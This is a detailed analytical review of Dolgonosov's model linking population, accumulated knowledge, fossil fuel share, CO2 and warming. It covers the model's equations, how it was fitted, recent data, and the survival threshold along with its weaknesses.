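C₀ is the 1650 level of 276 ppm, and ΔT is the warming since then in °C. Each doubling of CO2 adds 2.35 °C. Dolgonosov obtained the constant by plotting temperature against CO2 for 1880 to 2017. The equation has no delay between a rise in CO2 and the warming it causes, although the oceans take centuries to warm fully. The common estimate of 3 °C per doubling includes this later warming, so the model probably understates temperatures in its runs over thousands of years.

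Finally, warming raises the loss rate in the population equation:

l = l_s(1 + ΔT²/σ²)

Here σ is the temperature tolerance, the warming at which the loss doubles, and its best-fitting value is 1.14 °C. The loss is about 0.2 per cent of the population a year without warming, 0.9 per cent at 2 °C and 1.7 per cent at 3 °C. With the brake at full strength, the growth term adds at most about 1.9 per cent a year, so above roughly 3.2 °C of warming the population shrinks whatever its size.

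Savitch and colleagues also made the loss grow with the square of warming, but assumed that warming harms the population far less. For the same warming, the extra loss in Dolgonosov's best-fitting version is about eight times theirs.

Dolgonosov justifies the squared term by treating the pre-industrial temperature as the best one, since people have built their infrastructure around it. Any smooth curve is roughly a parabola close to its lowest point. But this approximation holds only for small departures, and the model applies it to departures of 3 °C and more. The model also keeps the best temperature at its 1650 level for thousands of years. If people adapted to that climate, they could presumably adapt at least partly to another in that time.

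### Why fewer people can mean more CO2

More people use more energy, which adds CO2, warms the planet and raises the loss rate. More people also produce more knowledge and keep it longer, which reduces the fossil share and eventually the warming. Whether a simulated civilisation survives depends on which of these effects is stronger.

Energy use responds to population at once, but knowledge takes generations to build up. The current fossil share corresponds to about 55 million books. With 9 billion people, active knowledge grows by about 1.3 million books a year at first and then more slowly, so it takes about 80 years to reach 150 million books and a fossil share of 41 per cent. Dolgonosov puts the share at about 70 per cent in the middle of the century and 40 per cent at its end. The CO2 released in the meantime stays in the air for a long time.

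If the population shrinks, so does its knowledge. A society with 150 million books' worth of active knowledge would gain 1.5 million a year and lose 0.5 million if it had 9 billion people, but gain only 0.5 million and lose 1.6 million if it had 3 billion. As knowledge shrinks, the fossil share rises again, which Dolgonosov explains by people falling back on readily available fuels that need no complex technology.

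The equations have a surprising consequence for emissions. If the population stays at a fixed size for centuries, until knowledge has stopped changing, the fitted values give these results:

| Population | Active knowledge, million books | Fossil share | CO2 added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 512 | 0.004 per cent | 0.0002 ppm |
| 8 billion | 328 | 1.6 per cent | 0.05 ppm |
| 6 billion | 184 | 26 per cent | 0.56 ppm |
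| 4 billion | 82 | 74 per cent | 0.86 ppm |
| 2 billion | 20 | 94 per cent | 0.39 ppm |

Long-run emissions are highest at about 4.4 billion people. A population that warming has pushed below 10 billion therefore ends up emitting more, and the additional warming reduces it further. In one of Dolgonosov's runs, the fossil share falls to 3.4 per cent by 3375 and then climbs, and the civilisation dies out in 5127, which he defines as having fewer than 100 million people left. In fast collapses, the return of fossil fuel matters less because the population falls so quickly that total emissions shrink even while the fossil share rises. Most of the harm then comes from CO2 already in the air.

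### The two control parameters

Dolgonosov left two parameters free when he fitted the model and varied them to see how the outcome changed. The coefficient of knowledge loss, ν, is the model's time unit (about 13 years) divided by the lifespan of knowledge in a world of 10.8 billion people. The temperature sensitivity, β, is 3.39 °C divided by the temperature tolerance.

| Parameter | Low value | Best-fitting value | High value |
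|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge loss, ν | 0.01: knowledge lasts about 1,200 years | 0.04: about 330 years | 0.1: about 140 years |
| Temperature sensitivity, β | 0: warming does no harm | 2.96: losses double at about 1.14 °C | 4: losses double at 0.85 °C |

Neither parameter changes during a run. Together they determine the critical curve, the line between survival and extinction.

Dolgonosov interprets ν as a measure of education, with better education lowering it. In the best-fitting version, a population of 7.7 billion loses about 0.4 per cent of its active knowledge each year, while about 0.8 per cent of people die. Knowledge is lost more slowly than people die because they teach it to others. The model has no variable for schools or teaching, but he suggests adding an equation for ν in a future extension.

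### Does each person produce the same amount of knowledge?

Dolgonosov chose a constant w because it reproduces hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer assumed instead that people produce more technology when they already have more of it. Korotayev (2005) found Kremer's explanation of hyperbolic growth very convincing, though rather complex.

The population record cannot distinguish Dolgonosov's assumption from Kremer's because, without the brake and the loss, the two models differ only in the unit of knowledge. In that case, Dolgonosov's equations make N proportional to e^(kq). If A stands for e^(kq), then A grows at the rate kwNA, which is Kremer's law with A as the level of technology. Dolgonosov's assumption became testable once he chose books as his unit.

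Dolgonosov (2025), in *Modeling the Knowledge Production Function Based on Bibliometric Information*, tested the assumption of constant output per person and dropped it. He fitted output per person to world data on patents from 1985 to 2020 and scientific articles from 2000 to 2018, and to new book titles in 30 countries from 1950 to 1996. Output rose by a factor of 2 to 2.7 over these periods. He considers constant output reasonable only for a society without modern computing. Okuducu and Aral (2017), in *Knowledge based dynamic human population models*, had already tried several alternatives, including output that rises exponentially with knowledge.

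Publication counts are an imperfect test, because people can publish more without learning more. Dolgonosov himself cites a study by Park and colleagues, who found that papers and patents have become less disruptive over time. Useful knowledge per person may therefore have grown more slowly than the counts suggest.

The brake limits the total rate of knowledge production, so the model's population ceiling is 1/(b_s w), where w is knowledge output per person. If w has really doubled while b_s has stayed the same, the ceiling falls from 10.8 billion to 5.4 billion. It is hard to see why the planet should support fewer people because each of them produces more knowledge.

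In *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, Dolgonosov (2026) lets output per person depend on accumulated knowledge and expects AI to increase both knowledge production and the noise that hinders it. But his worked solution for population holds output per person constant again and leaves out temperature, so it does not fix the 2020 model.

### What else the model leaves out

In the model, people can move off fossil fuel only by accumulating active knowledge. According to the table of long-run emissions, a stable world of 2 billion people would get 94 per cent of its energy from fossil fuel forever, even if it had inherited working solar technology. Fossil fuel also never runs out in the model. A stable population of 4 billion would burn about 39 trillion tonnes of oil equivalent in ten thousand years, roughly twenty times Warm's estimate of all the fossil fuel that people will ever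 extract.

The model has no prices or policies, so it cannot represent a carbon tax or a government's decision about power stations. Such decisions matter in Dolgonosov's own data, where the fossil share fell as nuclear power expanded from the mid-1970s and returned to its earlier trend after safety concerns halted that expansion. He treated the episode as a temporary deviation and left those years out of the fit. In the model by Moore and colleagues, which represents policy and cheaper technology, emissions reach zero by 2080 in the largest group of runs. In Dolgonosov's model, the fossil share is still about 40 per cent in 2100.

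The model also has no separate birth rate. Population growth can slow only through the brake or the loss term, which represent environmental pressure or lost knowledge. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a review of population models, attributes slower growth in developed countries to falling birth rates, which are associated with better education for women. It describes a model by Korotayev and two colleagues in which the spread of literacy slows population growth, whereas education in Dolgonosov's model can only help the population survive and grow.

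If families stay small by choice, the population could decline for centuries even if warming did no harm. Dolgonosov's population equation cannot produce such a decline. If it happened anyway, his other equations would have the smaller population lose knowledge and go back to fossil fuel.

Dolgonosov's model also leaves out inequality, although in HANDY a permanent, better-paid elite can cause a collapse even when nature is not overused. Everyone in Dolgonosov's model produces the same amount of knowledge, uses the same amount of energy and suffers equally from warming. In reality, rich countries use far more energy per head than poor ones, and poor people have less protection from heat. The model's single temperature tolerance averages over people who could cope with very different amounts of warming.

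## Fitting the knowledge-based model to the historical record

Dolgonosov took some of the numbers in these equations, such as the 3.39 °C in the temperature law, from separate regressions. He then fitted ten more to historical data in four steps. He repeated the four steps for each pair of values of the control parameters, knowledge loss (ν) and temperature sensitivity (β), in about 90 scenarios.

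| Step | Data | Years | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Population | US Census Bureau estimates | 1650–2017 | Population scale N_s, time scale τ_s, brake α, loss γ |
| 2. Fossil share of energy | BP statistics and a BP projection | 1960–1973, 2012–2016 and 2040 | Initial share f₀, effect of knowledge η |
| 3. CO2 | Historical CO2 records | 1800–2017 | Removal time τ_C, starting CO2 excess |
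| 4. Knowledge | Books in the Library of Congress | 1898–1982 | Knowledge scale Q_s, remainder Q_w |

Each step minimises the squared gap between the model's curve and a smooth trend drawn through the data. In the first three steps, Dolgonosov used recorded values for the variables that the other equations calculate. For example, he fitted the population equation using measured CO2 and the CO2 equation using recorded population. This prevents an error in one equation from affecting the fit of the next, but these steps do not test how well the equations work together.

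### Why every pair of control values needs its own fit

For ν = 0.04 and β = 2.96, the fit gives a population scale of 10.8 billion, a time scale of 13.3 years and a γ of 0.0284. Other values of β change these numbers slightly.

| Fitted value, with ν = 0.04 | β = 0 | β = 2.96 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population scale, billion | 10.4 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Time scale, years | 14.8 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
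| Loss, γ | 0.0225 | 0.0284 | 0.0316 |
| Brake, α | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.44 |
| Initial fossil share, f₀ | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| Effect of knowledge on fossil share, η | 0.0231 | 0.0217 | 0.0211 |
| Knowledge scale, million books | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.1 |

Warming does no harm in the left-hand column (β = 0) and doubles losses at 0.85 °C in the right-hand one (β = 4). Both versions match the historical data well because refitting strengthens the growth term enough to offset the extra losses from warming up to 2017. The growth term in the population equation is N² divided by the product of the population scale and the time scale. That product falls from 154 to 140 as β rises from 0 to 4, which makes growth about a tenth stronger.

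The compensation fails later because the losses rise with the square of the warming. Dolgonosov notes that the scenarios with ν = 0.04 do not visibly diverge until the middle of this century. As with the 2023 refit of World3, many parameter combinations fit the past about equally well.

### Population from 1650

Every run starts in 1650 with the population at 5.5 per cent of its scale. Dolgonosov drew one trend through the estimates for 1650–1950 and another through those for 1950–2017. He weighted each data point by the number of years since the previous one, so the period before 1950 carries 82 per cent of the weight. The slowdown in population growth and most of the warming came after 1950, in the period that carries the other 18 per cent.

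The squared errors partly correct this imbalance because they are calculated from populations in billions. A 5 per cent error is about 30 million people in 1650 and 370 million in 2017.

The missing birth rate is a more serious difficulty. If families became smaller by choice, the fitted values wrongly attribute part of the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s to environmental pressure and warming.

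### Fossil share: 38 missing years and one from the future

Dolgonosov fitted the fossil share to 19 years of records. He left out 1974–2011 because he regarded the nuclear expansion of those years as temporary.

The record no longer supports this argument. Evans and Nam report in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) that nuclear power reached an all-time high in 2025. Dolgonosov's own projection also has nuclear energy growing from 0.59 to 1.00 billion tonnes of oil equivalent a year by 2050.

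The omission hides a noticeable error. With recorded population as input, the fitted equations give a fossil share of about 90 per cent for 2000, whereas Port Economics, Management and Policy's *World Energy Consumption, 1965-2024* puts the actual share at 86 per cent.

The trend for this step also passes through BP's projection for 2040. The model's mid-century fossil share of about 70 per cent therefore depends partly on that projection, so its agreement with BP's outlook is not evidence for the model. Dolgonosov also extended the trends of the separate energy sources to 2050 and got 69 per cent, but he used that figure only as a comparison.

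At the other end of the record, the fit puts the "pre-industrial" fossil share at 96 per cent, although people in 1650 mostly burned wood. The share is so high because the energy statistics omit wood and dung that people gather for themselves. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Total electricity generation as share of primary energy* (2026), which uses the successor to BP's data, the figures include only commercial solid fuels. The 96 per cent therefore describes traded energy in the middle of the twentieth century.

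The model also applies its energy formula to earlier centuries. For a world of 1 billion people, the formula gives 0.66 billion tonnes of oil equivalent a year, nearly all of it from fossil fuels. That would have added about 18 ppm of CO2 to the atmosphere over the nineteenth century. The measured rise was about 13 ppm, and part of that came from clearing forests.

### CO2: is natural uptake counted twice?

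In the third step, the fitted starting excess is −0.0345, which puts the model's initial CO2 at about 267 ppm, below the 276 ppm it uses as the pre-industrial level. The low start probably offsets the surplus of early fossil emissions.

The removal time also changes, from 2.3 years in the original removal law to 106–118 years in the fitted scenarios. This is because the emission factor, 0.2194 ppm per billion tonnes of oil equivalent, comes from measured CO2 and so already includes natural uptake.

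According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, 86 per cent of it from fossil fuels, and energy-related CO2 emissions were 35.8 billion tonnes. That is about 2.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of oil equivalent from fossil fuels. One ppm of CO2 in the air contains 2.123 billion tonnes of carbon, so burning a billion tonnes of oil equivalent would add about 0.37 ppm if all the CO2 stayed in the air.

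Dolgonosov's factor is 59 per cent of that. The Australian science agency CSIRO reports in *Global carbon budget* (2026) that land and sea absorbed 49 per cent of all emissions over the past decade, including those from deforestation. The remaining 51 per cent, applied to this year's total of 43.3 billion tonnes, equals 58 per cent of the fossil emissions alone. This almost exactly matches Dolgonosov's 59 per cent, so the factor of 0.2194 already accounts in full for the uptake of recent decades.

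Any removal law applied on top of the 59 per cent counts some uptake twice. The size of the error depends on the removal time, as a comparison with Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013) shows. In *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, they added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air in 15 carbon-cycle models and tracked how much stayed there. Dolgonosov took his removal law from their results. The last two columns multiply his law by the 59 per cent.

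| Years after release | Share still in the air, average of models in Joos and colleagues | Factor of 0.2194, removal time 2.3 years | Factor of 0.2194, removal time 114 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 per cent | 35 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 100 | 41 per cent | 24 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 1,000 | 25 per cent | 14 per cent | 34 per cent |

The double counting would be severe with the original removal time of 2.3 years. The longer removal time avoids most of it. Over the historical period, the fitted law removes only about 8 per cent of the CO2 that the factor adds.

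The fitted version is quite accurate over the first century. Adding up the share of CO2 still in the air year by year gives 54 years, compared with the best estimate of 52 by Joos and colleagues. Over a thousand years, however, the fitted version gives about 414 years and the best estimate is about 310, so the model keeps a third too much CO2 in the air. This error matters more than the one in the historical fit because the model's runs extend over several thousand years.

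How fast the sea and land absorb CO2 does not depend on a model's starting date, although Dolgonosov expects the removal time to be of the same order as the shift in that date from 1650 to 1800. The 114-year removal time is better understood as a correction that reconciles a net emission factor with a removal law meant for gross emissions. He could have avoided the need for this correction by using about 0.37 ppm with the original 2.3 years and adding emissions from deforestation.

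The CO2 record cannot determine the removal time, because emissions have grown roughly exponentially. Under steady exponential growth, a constant share of emissions stays in the air whatever the shape of the removal curve, so very different curves can match the same history. Joos and colleagues used this property to work out which curves the twentieth-century record allows. The area under the curve over a hundred years could be between 34 and 58 years.

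The error could also be smaller than the table suggests. Joos and colleagues found that CO2 removal slows as CO2 and temperature rise. In one of their models, under a very high emissions scenario, more than 80 per cent of an added pulse of CO2 was still in the air after a thousand years. CO2 in Dolgonosov's runs can peak at about 650 ppm, where slower removal may be more accurate.

### Counting knowledge in books

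For the last step, Dolgonosov used the number of volumes in the Library of Congress, excluding pamphlets, as a record of world knowledge. He stopped at 1982 because the library then began to spend more of its budget on computer media, so book counts alone would have understated the later growth of knowledge.

He assumed that world knowledge equals the library's stock plus a constant, Q_w. The data don't show how many books in the world correspond to one in the library, so he set that ratio to 1 and called the unit a Library of Congress book. In the sample fit, the constant is 7.85 million books, slightly more than the library's average stock of 7.78 million over the period. Because the scale and the starting level are both adjustable, the library data can test only the shape of the model's knowledge curve.

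The book stock is also a poor measure of active knowledge. A library keeps books that nobody reads, so its stock is closer to a measure of all the knowledge ever produced. Dolgonosov is therefore looking for evidence of knowledge loss in a collection that is meant to lose as few books as possible. The stock also depends on the budget and buying policy of one institution in one country.

These weaknesses have a limited effect on the simulated futures, because the first three steps use knowledge in the model's own units and only the fourth converts those units into books. If the library had held twice as many books in every year, Q_s and Q_w would have doubled, and every projection of population, CO2 and temperature would have stayed the same. But the book data do affect the choice of the most likely scenario, because the fit to them counts for a quarter of the overall score.

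### How large the errors are

That score, the total deviation, is the average of four relative errors. Dolgonosov calculated each error by dividing the standard deviation of the fit by the average value of the quantity. The averages were 4.85 billion people, a fossil share of 0.907, a CO2 excess of 0.262 and 7.78 million books. Near the best-fitting point, the total deviation is about 1.6 per cent.

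The population error is about 0.08 billion. Population estimates are themselves uncertain by 4 to 5 per cent, or at least 0.3 billion people today, and Dolgonosov concludes that the model's accuracy is quite acceptable. The curve passes well within the uncertainty of the data, but the data are too uncertain to rank scenarios whose errors differ by a fraction of a per cent.

The 1.6 per cent also makes the fit look better than it is, because it measures the distance to smoothed trends, which have less scatter than the data, and leaves out years when the model fits the fossil-share record poorly. In 2000, the fitted share was about 5 per cent too high in relative terms.

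Dolgonosov held no data back for validation. The paper gives no reason, but he had little data to spare. Without 2012–2016, the fossil-share fit would have used only a forecast and 14 years in which the share hardly changed. The effect of warming is even harder to test. In the best-fitting version, losses double at 1.14 °C, which the model's temperature law reaches at about 388 ppm of CO2. The air passed that level around 2010, so only the last seven or eight of the 367 years in the population fit lie beyond that tolerance. Setting those years aside for testing would have left almost no strong warming to fit.

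### The record since 2018

Data from the years after the paper's series end allow a short test that Dolgonosov could not have run. In the table below, the middle column gives the results of the best-fitting equations when they use recorded population and, for temperature, recorded CO2 as well.

| Quantity | Fitted equations | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in CO2, 2019–2025 | About 15 ppm | 15.6 ppm |
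| Fossil share of energy, 2023 | 83 per cent | 81.5 per cent |
| Fossil fuel burned, 2025, billion tonnes of oil equivalent | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Warming in 2025, relative to 1850–1900 | 1.3 °C | 1.43 ± 0.13 °C |

The CO2 figure is the best of these. IGCC (2026), the yearly Indicators of Global Climate Change report, gives 425.6 ppm for 2025, 3.8 per cent more than in 2019. CSIRO expects 427.7 ppm for 2026. The model also matches the longer acceleration. Its CO2 rises by about 0.8 ppm a year in the 1960s and 2.3 in 2011–2020, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Carbon dioxide levels increase by record amount to new highs in 2024* (2025) reports 0.8 and 2.4.

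Part of the recent agreement is luck, because the model overestimates fossil fuel use by about 4 per cent. Its fossil fuel use rises by 13 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while actual use rose by 9 per cent. CO2 still rose slightly faster than in the model, partly because the land absorbed much less of it during the 2023–24 El Niño. CSIRO reports that this uptake has since recovered, and that total emissions grew by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent in the decade before. If emissions stay flat, the model will increasingly overstate them.

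Dolgonosov's fossil share of primary energy, 85.5 per cent for 2016, cannot be compared directly with the 86.2 per cent that Evans and Nam report for 2025, because the statistical method has changed. Evans and Nam describe the 2025 figure as a record low, although it is higher than Dolgonosov's. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, explain that the older method multiplied solar, wind and hydropower by about 2.5 to show how much fuel a power station would have needed to produce the same electricity. The new method counts only the electricity itself, so low-carbon sources look smaller and fossil fuels larger throughout the series.

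On the older method, the Energy Institute's *A year of record highs in an energy hungry world* puts the fossil fuel share at 82 per cent for 2022 and 81.5 per cent for 2023. The share therefore fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year after 2016, compared with about 0.4 in the model. Wind and solar, which Evans and Nam say have grown fivefold in a decade, account for much of the difference. The model cannot represent a technology that suddenly becomes cheap. Comparing the amount of fossil fuel burned avoids the accounting problem, since both methods count coal, oil and gas by their full heat content.

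The model's warming must be adjusted before it is compared with the 1.43 °C in WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), because the model measures warming from 1650 and WMO from the 1850–1900 average. For the CO2 level of 2025, the model's temperature law gives 1.46 °C of warming since 1650. By 1850–1900, CO2 was already about 290 ppm, which corresponds to 0.16 °C of warming under the same law. Subtracting this gives 1.30 °C on WMO's baseline, at the lower edge of WMO's uncertainty range.

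The gap is similar in 2026. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January to September at about 1.47 °C, and the law gives 1.32 °C for this year's CO2. A strong El Niño has been warming the planet since August, so neither year proves that the law is wrong. The law may still underestimate warming, though, because its regression attributes all warming since 1880 to CO2. Methane and nitrous oxide have also warmed the planet, while particles from burning fuel have cooled it. The law will hold only as long as their combined effect keeps changing in step with CO2.

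## The survival threshold in the knowledge-based model and how far to trust it

Versions of the model that fit the past about equally well lead to opposite futures. In every run, the population either settles above 10 billion or dies out, depending on knowledge loss (ν) and temperature sensitivity (β). Dolgonosov ran the scenarios over several thousand years and extended some to a million years to find the boundary between the two outcomes.

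### The critical curve

The critical curve gives the highest sensitivity to warming, β, that a society can survive at each rate of knowledge loss, ν. With no knowledge loss, this limit is β = 3.415, which corresponds to a temperature tolerance of 0.99 °C. A society with a lower tolerance dies out even if it loses no knowledge. The limit falls slowly at first, to about 3.4 at ν = 0.01 and 2.96 at ν = 0.04. It drops steeply beyond ν = 0.043 and reaches zero at ν = 0.0467, where knowledge lasts about 320 years in a world of 10 billion people. If knowledge is lost faster than that, only a society that warming cannot harm will survive.

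A doomed society lasts longer the closer it is to the curve. At β = 4 it dies out between 2300 and 2400, whatever the knowledge loss. With ν = 0.05 and β = 2.5, just past the end of the curve, it lasts 280,000 years. Dolgonosov calls such a society metastable and notes that much could change in that time.

The runs close to the curve show how narrow the boundary is.

| ν | β | First population peak | Low point | Outcome |
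|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 9.0 billion in 2050 | 4.8 billion in 2512 | Settles at 10.4 billion |
| 0.01 | 3.40 | 9.0 billion in 2050 | None | Extinct by 2940 |
| 0.04 | 2.96 | 9.3 billion in 2058 | 7.7 billion in 2381 | Settles above 10 billion |
| 0.04 | 2.97 | 9.3 billion in 2058 | 7.7 billion in 2391 | Extinct in 20292 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 9.3 billion in 2058 | 7.5 billion in 2427 | Extinct in 5127 |

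The first two societies differ in temperature tolerance by 0.003 °C, and their populations are practically the same until 2300. The runs with β = 2.96 and 2.97 both have 8.9 billion people in 2100, and their curves stay indistinguishable for more than three thousand years, whereas Nitzbon's similar-looking runs separated after 800 years.

### Where the switch comes from

The population equation explains the two outcomes. Let z be the population as a fraction of its scale, 10.8 billion in the best-fitting version. Once people have accumulated a lot of knowledge, the environmental brake is at full strength and the equation becomes

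dz/dx = z [z(1 − z) − μ], with μ = γ(1 + β² ln²(C/C₀))

Here x is time in units of 13.3 years, C is the CO2 concentration and C₀ is its pre-industrial level. γ is the loss without warming, and μ is the loss with warming.

The population is steady when z(1 − z) equals μ. The product z(1 − z) is largest at z = ½, where it equals ¼, so a steady population can exist only if μ is at most ¼. Below that limit there are two steady states:

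z = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ)) / 2

The larger equilibrium is stable and the smaller one is unstable. A population between them grows towards the larger one, and a population below the smaller one shrinks to zero.

With γ = 0.0284 and β = 2.96, the limit occurs when 1 + 8.76 ln²(C/C₀) equals 8.80. This gives ln(C/C₀) = 0.944, which corresponds to about 710 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 and 3.39 × 0.944 = 3.2 °C of warming. The two steady states approach each other as the planet warms.

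| Warming since 1650 | Upper steady state | Lower steady state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 billion | 0.3 billion |
| 1 °C | 10.2 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 2 °C | 9.4 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 3 °C | 7.2 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 3.2 °C | 5.4 billion | 5.4 billion |
| More than 3.2 °C | None | None |

The first two degrees of warming lower the upper state by about a tenth, and the next 1.2 °C removes it.

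The two runs at ν = 0.01 cross this limit, which for them is about 2.6 °C. Warming peaks at about 2.7 °C in 2228, so for a time neither society has a steady state and both populations fall. Survival depends on how many people are left when the planet has cooled enough for the steady states to return. In the surviving run, the population stops falling at 4.8 billion, a size at which growth and loss balance only if warming is 2.60 °C, just under the limit. The population is then exactly at the lower steady state. As the planet keeps cooling, that state drops below 4.8 billion and the population can grow again. In the other run, losses are slightly higher and the population falls below the lower steady state before it can recover.

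At ν = 0.04 the switch works differently. Warming first peaks at about 2.9 °C, below the limit of 3.2 °C, so both societies survive this peak. The outcome then depends on whether the model removes old CO2 faster than the society emits new CO2. A lasting population of 7.7 billion would still get about 3 per cent of its energy from fossil fuel, which adds roughly 0.09 ppm a year. Several centuries after the peak, the model removes old CO2 at about the same rate. If removal is slightly faster than emissions, the planet cools, the population grows, knowledge accumulates and emissions fall further. If removal is slightly slower, all of these changes reverse. With β = 2.97 the reversal takes almost 18,000 years. Warming then reaches 3.6 °C in the year 20181, and the society is gone 111 years later.

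### What the 2026 paper changes

Dolgonosov derived the same limit of ¼ in July 2026, for a more general equation in which v is the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge:

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv

Here a measures how strongly knowledge speeds up further production, b is the brake from limited resources and environmental damage, and c is the loss. Dolgonosov's μ is bc/a, as in the 2020 model, except that c is now constant instead of rising with warming. If μ is above ¼, production always falls to zero. If it is below ¼, the outcome depends on the starting rate. With μ at 0.05, for example, a society that starts at 5 per cent of the maximum rate collapses, while one that starts at 10 per cent climbs to 95 per cent. Dolgonosov applies the same result to population.

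The knowledge-based model adds the possibility that a, b and c all grow as knowledge accumulates. If the brake and the losses together grow faster than a, μ rises until it passes ¼. In his example μ rises so slowly that production seems to have levelled off for good, and it collapses only after about 2.1 million time units. He expects AI to raise both a and c. He writes that the data needed to calibrate this version do not yet exist.

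He fitted the version with constant coefficients to international patent applications since 1998, which gave μ = 0.04, far below the limit. This result depends on his assumption that c is 1 per cent a year, because μ is proportional to c. He chose that value because he took the lifetime of a technology to be about a century. The fit also leaves out warming, the factor that pushes μ over the limit in the 2020 model.

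### Is humanity at the edge?

Dolgonosov's best-known conclusion is that civilisation is "at the edge of stability". He reached it by comparing how well the model fits historical data with different parameter values. Along the critical curve, the total deviation from the data is smallest at ν = 0.04. He then held ν at that value, varied β, and found that the deviation is smallest when β is between 2.96 and 2.97, which is where the critical curve lies.

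The data cannot show which side of the survival threshold humanity is on. Dolgonosov describes a range of versions, with ν from 0.03 to 0.044 and β from 2.7 to 3.3, whose total deviation is about 1.63 per cent, almost the same as at the best point. This range includes both survival and extinction. At ν = 0.04 and β = 2.7, the population never falls below 8.5 billion after its first peak and then recovers. At the same ν with β = 3.3, the planet reaches its highest temperature in 2567 and the society then dies out. Tolerance across the range runs from 1.03 to 1.26 °C, while a difference of only 0.004 °C separates survival from extinction.

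Nothing in the equations requires the best fit to be on the curve. The fit uses records up to 2017, while the curve depends on what happens thousands of years later. The best fit falls on the curve by coincidence, and only if both calculations are accurate to about 0.01 in β.

The threshold values are not that accurate, because the curve also depends on the model's fixed parameters. If each doubling of CO2 warmed the planet by the commonly estimated 3 °C and the tolerance stayed the same, the limit of 3.2 °C would correspond to about 580 ppm rather than 710. The surviving run at β = 2.96 peaks at about 650 ppm, so it would cross the limit. The hothouse climate described by Chavez and colleagues, if it exists, would make survival harder still. The model also errs in the opposite direction by keeping about a third too much CO2 in the air over a thousand years.

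Dolgonosov found that the height of the first population peak, relative to the level the population would reach without warming, depends on the sensitivity to warming, β, but not on the rate of knowledge loss, ν. The same is true of the peak's date. Better population data in the coming decades could therefore reveal β but not ν. That would leave the outcome uncertain if β is between about 2.97 and 3.39, where a society survives at ν = 0.01 but dies out at ν = 0.04.

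Dolgonosov is more cautious in his conclusion than in his abstract. He writes that the accuracy of the forecasts is unclear because the model is so simplified, and that the main result is the qualitative picture of how the factors interact. The existence of a threshold is part of that picture, since it follows from the form of the equation for any parameter values. But the claim that humanity is at the threshold is quantitative, and the fit does not support it.

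### Why the curve depends on the length of the run

Because the model removes CO2 ever more slowly, even small constant emissions eventually reach the limit. With the fitted removal time, τ_C, of about 114 years, emissions of J ppm a year produce an excess after t years of

J τ_C [(1 + t/τ_C)^0.765 − 1] / 0.765

The table gives the constant emissions that would raise CO2 from its pre-industrial level to the 710 ppm limit. For comparison, burning fossil fuel adds about 2.8 ppm a year in the model today.

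| Length of run | Constant emissions that reach the limit | Share of today's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.62 ppm a year | 22 per cent |
| 10,000 years | 0.10 ppm a year | 3.4 per cent |
| 100,000 years | 0.016 ppm a year | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 million years | 0.003 ppm a year | 0.1 per cent |

A society can therefore look safe in a run of ten thousand years and die out in a longer one, as the run with β = 2.97 does. Dolgonosov ran the model for up to a million years near the curve, but that cutoff is also a choice. If any knowledge is lost, active knowledge levels off and the fossil share never quite reaches zero. At 10.3 billion people and ν = 0.04, the share is about 0.001 per cent, which adds only about 10 ppm in a million years, but even this would eventually cross the limit. Strictly, the equations allow permanent survival only if people lose no knowledge or warming does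 them no harm. Otherwise, the curve separates societies that die out during the run from those that survive to its end.

In reality, the weathering of rocks removes CO2 over hundreds of thousands of years, so tiny constant emissions would not accumulate forever. The late collapses also require more fuel than the planet may hold. Warming of 3.6 °C in the year 20181 implies about 800 ppm of CO2. Even allowing for old CO2 still in the air, people would have to burn at least 1.5 trillion tonnes of oil equivalent after the first temperature peak, on top of at least 1.7 trillion before it. The total is at least one and a half times Warm's estimate of all the fossil fuel people will ever extract. The collapses of the 2300s do not depend on such long runs, but they require a β of about 4, well outside the range that fits best.

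### Small populations before 1650

The lower steady state, about 0.31 billion people without warming, conflicts with human history, because much smaller populations grew for thousands of years in the distant past. In the fitted equations, a population of a few million shrinks by about 0.2 per cent a year, halving every 325 years.

Running the equations backwards from 1650 gives the same threshold. The population approaches 0.31 billion and never falls below it, however far back the run goes. This is a fair test, unlike World3's backward runs, because the lower steady state is unstable, so small errors shrink in reverse.

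Dolgonosov found in 2016 that growth over the last thousand years, up to the late twentieth century, follows the squared term alone. The 2020 model adds a loss that cancels about half of the growth in 1650. The model still fits the years since 1650 well because a stronger squared term compensates for the loss, but this compensation fails for earlier years. The 2026 version could fix this because it lets the loss start small and grow with knowledge, but Dolgonosov did not test it on early populations.

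The model's loss term fails before 1650, and this affects its most alarming result, that civilisation either returns to 10 billion people or vanishes. In the model, a population that drops below the lower steady state cannot recover unless the planet cools fast enough. But the historical record shows small populations growing for thousands of years with far less knowledge than the survivors of a modern collapse would have. The extinction threshold of 100 million people is larger than the whole human population was for most of its history. A great fall that leaves a small surviving population is at least as consistent with the record as extinction, and the equations exclude it only because of the loss term.

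### Warming or smaller families

In the best-fitting version, the equations give a loss due to warming of about 0.28 per cent of the population in 2017, or 21 million people a year. Dolgonosov's own source gives about 59 million deaths a year from all causes, so warming would account for more than a third of them.

The model's loss is nearly forty times the number of heat-related deaths estimated by the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health. The review puts these deaths at an average of 546,000 a year between 2012 and 2021, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. That total includes deaths that would have happened in a cooler climate, but leaves out deaths from hunger, disease and storms.

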